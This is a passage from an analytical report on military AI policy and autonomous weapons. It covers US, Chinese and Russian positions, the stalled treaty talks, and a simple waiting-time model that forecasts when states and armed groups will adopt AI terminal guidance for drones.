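Under Biden, the Pentagon barely altered Directive 3000.09, and the United States voted for the first UN resolution. The government also launched a declaration on responsible military AI that more than 50 states endorsed. Under Trump, the United States voted against a later resolution, cancelled Biden's guidance and punished Anthropic. Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" came seven weeks before the Iran campaign began. The timing of these policy changes fits the change of government better than it fits any battlefield event.

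Rivalry with China had been growing before either administration, and officials and companies both give it as a reason for moving faster. China shows that a military can seek autonomy as strongly in peacetime as in war. CIGI cites Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022 and found prototypes of AI for piloting unmanned combat vehicles and for identifying and striking targets. They suggest that one motive is Chinese leaders' distrust of their own generals. Beijing has expressed support on and off for some kind of international ban.

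Commercial interest is harder to separate from the other factors. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 under pressure from its staff. By 2025, when military AI had become a much larger business, it had dropped the principle behind that decision. Luke Barnes, a New York University researcher quoted by CIGI, expects a race to the bottom if the Pentagon rewards whichever company first crosses an ethical line. The Pentagon rewarded a supplier that accepted its terms on the same day it punished one that did not, though OpenAI would reply that it kept its limits.

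The war in Ukraine still matters to American policy and to companies as an example that people cite. Amodei pointed to it when explaining which weapons Anthropic would support. CSIS cites Russia's drones in arguing that indefinite caution is not neutral and that American forces should start experimenting with autonomy in their own exercises. Without the war, advocates of looser rules would have had a weaker case, though the administration that adopted their case would probably have moved in the same direction.

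### Can a norm that never settled erode?

One objection to the claim that the wars eroded limits on AI weapons is that nobody had agreed on a limit, so wartime practice filled a gap in the rules. American policy never required a person in the loop, Russia reserved the right to define human control for itself, and the Geneva principles of 2019 were not binding.

Treaty law had no definite limits on military AI to weaken, and national policy largely had none either, but Google had a definite rule and dropped it. There are also unwritten expectations. Governments at war still insist that people make the final decision, as Admiral Brad Cooper did over Iran, which they would probably not do if they thought nobody expected it. But this expectation has been weakened by reinterpretation, as vague limits usually are. Approval now often means choosing a target a few seconds earlier or checking a name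 on a list that software produced.

Supporters of a treaty reply that growing support shows a norm forming. Human Rights Watch counted 30 governments in favour of a ban in 2020, and Stop Killer Robots has since counted more than 120 in favour of some binding instrument. The lists measure different things, and the longer one includes countries outside the CCW, but support has probably grown. The trend is probably also weak, because a norm can gain support among countries that don't use a weapon while losing force among those that do. Few of the supporters have fought with these weapons, and Russia, Israel and the United States all oppose binding rules.

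Because of that division, the treaty's supporters must either spend two more years on talks in Geneva, where Russia and the United States each have a veto, or take the subject to the General Assembly. A majority there could open negotiations but could not make the countries whose armies use these weapons sign the resulting treaty.

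## Forecasting how soon autonomy will spread

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons run through 2028, and the weapons may spread a good deal before then. The speed at which earlier weapons spread is a rough guide to how fast this could happen, as long as the forecast concerns events that outsiders can check.

### Four events to forecast

The forecast that "autonomy will spread" is too vague to be proved wrong because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is, as Just Security found at the Pentagon. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) is a better model. It asked for the chance that the US military would admit, within a year, to using such a drone to identify and attack a person. The drone had to meet the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon and have worked autonomously during the attack, and someone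 with authority to speak on the matter had to confirm this. An administrator later voided the question, so it was never answered.

Official statements are a sensible test of what governments do openly, but they are unreliable for secret programmes and armed groups. The best evidence for those is wreckage or flight records that investigators publish in enough detail for others to examine.

| Event | What counts | What doesn't |
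|---|---|---|
| A further state makes sustained use of AI terminal guidance | At least ten attacks in three months by a state other than Russia and Ukraine | Tests, flights to fixed coordinates, older missiles such as the Javelin |
| A state-backed armed group uses AI terminal guidance | One attack in combat | Fibre-optic or radio control, a box drawn on a video |
| An unsponsored armed group uses AI terminal guidance | One attack in combat | The same, and foiled plots |
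| A state openly makes strikes on people without human approval of each target routine | Officials say that units regularly let weapons choose which people or occupied vehicles to attack | Mines, missile defences, one-off trials, use that nobody admits |

Drones that choose their own targets also count for the first three events, since they need at least as much software. The event for states requires sustained use because a state other than Russia and Ukraine has probably used AI terminal guidance already, so a forecast of first use would mostly predict when somebody discloses it.

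Tests don't count because they are well ahead of combat use. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target using a map a person had drawn, but Sweden may never use it in a war. Mines don't count because they attack people without anyone's approval, and the five European governments that left the mine ban have openly claimed the right to lay them.

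### How long earlier weapons took

The lags from radar, codebreaking and drones form a small reference class. If no user had appeared by a known date, the table gives the time elapsed up to that date.

| Weapon or technique, and first use in war | Later user | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| British bombe, March 1940 | United States, taught by Britain | 38 months |
| | Any country that nobody taught | None known in 34 years |
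| British H2S radar, January 1943 | Germany, copying a wreck | 17 months |
| American Predator, November 2001 | Israel | About 3 years |
| | Britain | 6½ years |
| | Pakistan | Almost 14 years |
| | India, with its own design | None in 22 years |
| Turkish TB2, September 2016 | Azerbaijan | 4 years |
| Shahed in Russian hands, September 2022 | United States, copying it | 41 months |
| Islamic State's armed quadcopters, 2016 | Myanmar resistance | 5 years |
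| | Colombian groups | 7 years |
| | JNIM | 7 years |
| | ISWAP | 8 years |
| FPV drones, 2022 | Hezbollah | About 2 years |
| | Rebels in Mali | At most 3 years |
| Fibre-optic FPV drones, 2024 | Hezbollah | About 2 years |
| AI terminal guidance, 2024 or earlier | Any armed group | None known in 2 years |

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, finds that Hezbollah began operating FPV drones as early as June 2024 but used few of them until after that autumn's fighting with Israel. Measuring adoption by first use would therefore overstate how quickly the group took them up.

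The seven cases in which a state adopted the weapon have a median lag of 41 months. Adding the two cases with no adoption raises the median to 48 months. The full correction for non-adoption is probably much larger, because historians rarely write about weapons that nobody copied. Only 54 states have any large armed drone 25 years after the first Predator strike, so the median lag across all states is longer than 25 years.

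The armed groups that adopted a new kind of drone took a median of five years to do so. Without Hezbollah, which had a state sponsor, the median is seven years. There are only seven lags in the sample, and four of them start from the same event, Islamic State's use of quadcopters around Mosul.

The table leaves out the gap of about two years between Ukraine's one-off test in 2024 and Russia's attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Tyson (2026), *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, reports the test, which became public only in June 2026. By then, according to Ukrainian officials, Russia had already begun its own trials. Russia probably developed the capability without copying Ukraine, so the gap doesn't measure diffusion.

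### The simplest waiting-time model

A median lag can be turned into a probability by assuming that an event has the same chance of happening every month until it happens. Let m be the median lag in months, the time by which the event has an even chance of having happened. The chance that it still hasn't happened then halves every m months, so the chance that it happens within t months is

P(by t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

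With m = 24, the chance is 29 percent within 12 months (1 − 2^(−0.5)) and 65 percent within 36 months (1 − 2^(−1.5)). This works out to a little under 3 percent each month.

| Median lag (m) | Within 12 months | Within 36 months | By end of 2027 (13 months) | By end of 2030 (49 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 88% | 53% | 94% |
| 24 months | 29% | 65% | 31% | 76% |
| 48 months | 16% | 41% | 17% | 51% |
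| 84 months | 9% | 26% | 10% | 33% |

The calculation is most sensitive to m. Raising m from two years, Hezbollah's lag, to the seven years typical of unsponsored groups cuts the chance by the end of 2030 from 76 to 33 percent.

The lags in the reference class may be too long for these forecasts, because most of them measure how long a particular state or group took, while the events above happen as soon as any suitable user acts. If 20 armed groups each had a median wait of 20 years, and their chances were independent, the median wait for the first of them would be only one year. Real groups watch one another and differ greatly in skill, so the real wait would be longer, but the forecast probability for "any group" should still be higher than for ISWAP alone.

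No case has been confirmed among armed groups so far, however, which is evidence of slower spread. The chance of two years without a case would have been 25 percent if the median lag were 12 months, and 71 percent if it were 48 months. Two years without a confirmed case therefore favour the slower rate by almost three to one, or by less if groups have used the software unnoticed.

There are good reasons to doubt that the monthly chance is constant:

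- It may rise. A group has to find the computer, the software and an engineer before it can attack, and all three are becoming easier to find. Poda warns that the AI tools that save her newsroom hours of work do the same for Russian drone developers.
- It may fall. The most capable users tend to go first, and those who remain have less money, fewer engineers or less need.
- It may jump. A state can use a weapon in combat only while it is fighting, so the outbreak of a war matters more than a year of steady engineering.

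If the monthly chance grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the exponent becomes −(t/m)², and the forecast changes even if the median stays the same. With m = 24, this lowers the chance within 12 months to 16 percent and raises the chance within 36 months to 79 percent, compared with a constant rate. A constant-rate model would then overstate the danger for 2027 and understate it for 2030.

A ceasefire in Ukraine could raise or lower the chance that autonomy spreads soon. It would remove the main source of combat data but free drones, factories and experienced engineers for export.

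### What others have forecast

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has the most relevant published forecasts. On a 2025 Metaculus question, 17 forecasters predicted when any member of the G-20, a group of large economies, will field lethal AI weapons that work without a person in the loop. Their median date was May 2031, with a one-in-four chance that it will happen before late April 2029. The user crule asked whether the United States will sign a treaty prohibiting such weapons before 2031. Forecasters put the chance at 11 percent in December 2024, and the forecast on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021) was 5 percent by October 2025. Anthony (2018), in *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge*, asked how many leading companies would promise not to develop autonomous weapons.

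Research institutes have mostly forecast related subjects. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024) reports estimates that professional forecasters made in 2022 about AI in nuclear command systems. Most of the estimates cover five years, so many can be checked in 2027.

Ukrainian officials have made bolder forecasts. Zelenskyy told the UN in September 2026 that there was a real possibility that AI, and not only people, would begin making life-and-death decisions on the battlefield from the following year, according to *Volodymyr Zelensky a déclaré à l'ONU que la guerre en Ukraine*. AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reports that Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, predicts a "war of operating systems" with Russia if the current war continues. Each side's networks would propose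 decisions from front-line units up to strategic command. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) gives two dated goals from Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelenskyy had dismissed as defence minister in July.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About six of the top ten AI companies will pledge not to develop autonomous weapons | Summer 2018 | November 2018 | Two did |
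| A G-20 country fields fully autonomous weapons, median May 2031 | November 2025 | When it happens | Disputed since July 2026 |
| The US signs a treaty prohibiting them, 5% | October 2025 | End of 2030 | No treaty exists |
| "Slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict, 80% | October 2025 | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Tsvok's war of operating systems | June 2026 | 2029 to 2031 | Not yet due |
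| AI may begin deciding on the battlefield (Zelenskyy) | September 2026 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| A humanoid robot in combat (Fedorov) | September 2026 | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| A Russian position taken without infantry (Fedorov) | September 2026 | September 2027 | Not yet due |

In the only forecast with a clear result, forecasters expected far more restraint from companies than the companies showed. One result can't establish a bias, but the forecast about the G-20 also looks too cautious. Russia belongs to the G-20, and if the Ukrainian investigators are right, it attacked with a fully autonomous weapon almost three years before the date by which forecasters saw a one-in-four chance of a member fielding one. However, the question's short wording doesn't settle whether a trial with a few drones counts as fielding.

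Forecasters gave an 80 percent chance that "slaughterbots", a nickname for small drones that hunt people by themselves, would kill 50 people outside a war by 2035, but only a 75 percent chance that a G-20 army would field autonomous weapons by July 2037. These forecasts are hard to reconcile. Either forecasters expect criminals and terrorists to use autonomous weapons before the largest armies do, or the two questions use different definitions. The first seems unlikely, given how slowly groups without state sponsors took up simpler drones.

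The officials were partly trying to persuade people. Zelenskyy was arguing that wars should end before AI makes such decisions. Fedorov was launching an initiative that combines investment, production and research (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*), so ambitious dates help him attract money. His second goal resembles the robots-only assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, so people may disagree about whether he has met it.

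### Estimates for the end of 2027 and of 2030

The ranges below are this report's own judgement, based on the waiting-time model and adjusted for what the model leaves out. Each range gives the chance that, by the date shown, the event has happened and the public has good evidence of it.

| Event | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A further state makes sustained use of AI terminal guidance | 35–50% | 70–85% |
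| A state-backed armed group uses AI terminal guidance | 20–35% | 55–75% |
| An unsponsored armed group uses AI terminal guidance | 10–20% | 35–55% |
| A state openly makes strikes on people without human approval of each target routine | 2–6% | 10–20% |

The chances of these events are linked. If any company began selling cheap guidance modules without asking who was buying, the first three would all happen sooner.

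**A further state.** The four-year median lag gives a 17 percent chance by the end of 2027 and a 51 percent chance by the end of 2030. Those figures are too low, because several states already have most of what they need and some are at war or close to it. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the 2026 war with Iran is clear evidence of an era of "precise mass", in which armies use large numbers of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons. Secrecy is the main reason not to raise the estimate further, since the Pentagon would discuss the AI in its LUCAS drones only in a classified setting. Finding target-recognition software in recovered wreckage would raise the estimate sharply, as would a new war involving Israel, Turkey, India or Pakistan. Lasting ceasefires would lower it.

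For Hezbollah, a state-backed group, two-year lags give estimates of 31 and 76 percent. The forecast ranges are mostly below these figures because Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones already get past jamming, and DW, the German broadcaster, reports that neither Russia nor Ukraine has found a way to detect such drones. The Institute for the Study of War also thinks that Hezbollah's long reliance on rockets and missiles discouraged its commanders from investing in small drones, and similar habits could delay another change. An effective Israeli defence against fibre-optic drones would raise the estimate, because Hezbollah would then need an alternative. An Iranian decision to arm its partners with AI-guided drones would also raise it, and a settlement between Israel and Hezbollah would lower it.

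**An unsponsored group.** The seven-year lag gives 10 and 33 percent for a typical group. Hundreds of groups now use drones, so the first group to use autonomy is likely to do so sooner. The hardware is not very hard to get. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the small computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not on sale in Russia but was available through resale markets. Engineers remain scarce, though, and most of these groups face little jamming. If armies in the Sahel or Colombia started to jam heavily, their opponents would have a much stronger reason to look for guidance software. A wide shift to fibre-optic control would lower the estimate.

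**Open and routine strikes without approval.** No weapon in the reference class is a good comparison for this event, because it depends on what a government is willing to say publicly. Earlier limits are a mixed guide. The United States began targeted killing by drone two years after Israel openly adopted such a policy, and Russia's neighbours announced they were leaving the mine ban three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But no government now claims a right to use poison gas, though armies have used it repeatedly for more than a century.

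Governments have good reason to stay quiet about this too. Russia and Ukraine both say that software offers options and a commander chooses. Marina Miron of King's College London, quoted in Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), says that it is impossible to find out how far that is true, and that commanders under time pressure often do what AI suggests. There is therefore a much higher chance, perhaps 50 to 70 percent, that by the end of 2030 some army will regularly attack people without real human approval of each target, whether or not it says so.

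Some signs point towards more openness to autonomy. Tsvok says Ukraine keeps a person in the loop, but that AI may eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had a provision on human control of lethal weapons removed from a UN draft in late September 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks whether a country fighting for survival owes anyone an explanation. A revised Directive 3000.09 that dropped the standard of human judgment would raise the estimate most. If Congress instead enacted the Senate committee's rules, as Liang describes them, the estimate would fall for the United States but hardly change for Russia.

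### How much later without the wars

The right comparison is with a world that lacks the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Lebanon and Iran but still has other conflicts, such as those in Sudan, Myanmar and the Sahel. In the model, a war that cuts a median lag from 96 months to 48 brings the median date forward by four years and raises the chance that the event happens by the end of 2030 from 30 to 51 percent. The delays below are also judgements, and they are less certain than the probabilities because nobody will ever observe a world without these wars.

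Without the war in Ukraine, sustained use by another state would probably come two to four years later. The American LUCAS drone is evidence for a large effect. US forces used it in combat seven months after unveiling it, according to The Washington Times, and defence officials quoted by the Deccan Herald attributed the shortened timetable to lessons from Ukraine. But LUCAS grew out of a target aircraft that its maker had designed to imitate the Shahed in training, as Defense News (2026) reports, so some of the engineering was already done. Turkey had also been advertising autonomous features on the Kargu-2 before 2022. Part of the delay would come from states having fewer chances to use these systems without a war to fight in.

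The delay would be longer for a state-backed group, perhaps three to six years. Hezbollah's need for drones that survive jamming comes from fighting Israel, and the exchange between Russia and Iran grew out of the war in Ukraine. Without these wars, Iran would have less to pass on, and its partners would have less reason to ask for it.

An unsponsored group would probably follow one to three years later. The war in Ukraine seems to have sped up the spread of small armed drones by only a year or two, since the insurgencies in Colombia and the Sahel have their own causes and hobby drones would have become cheaper anyway. The war's effect on the spread of AI guidance may be somewhat larger, because it created much of the demand for cheap guidance modules.

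The hardest event to forecast is a state openly giving up human approval, and a delay of three to ten years is little more than a guess. American policy has followed changes of government and rivalry with China more closely than events on the battlefield. Still, only the war in Ukraine has shown armies what happens when jamming prevents them from asking a person to approve each strike. A war between the United States and China would put both under the same pressure from the first days, even if Russia had never invaded Ukraine.
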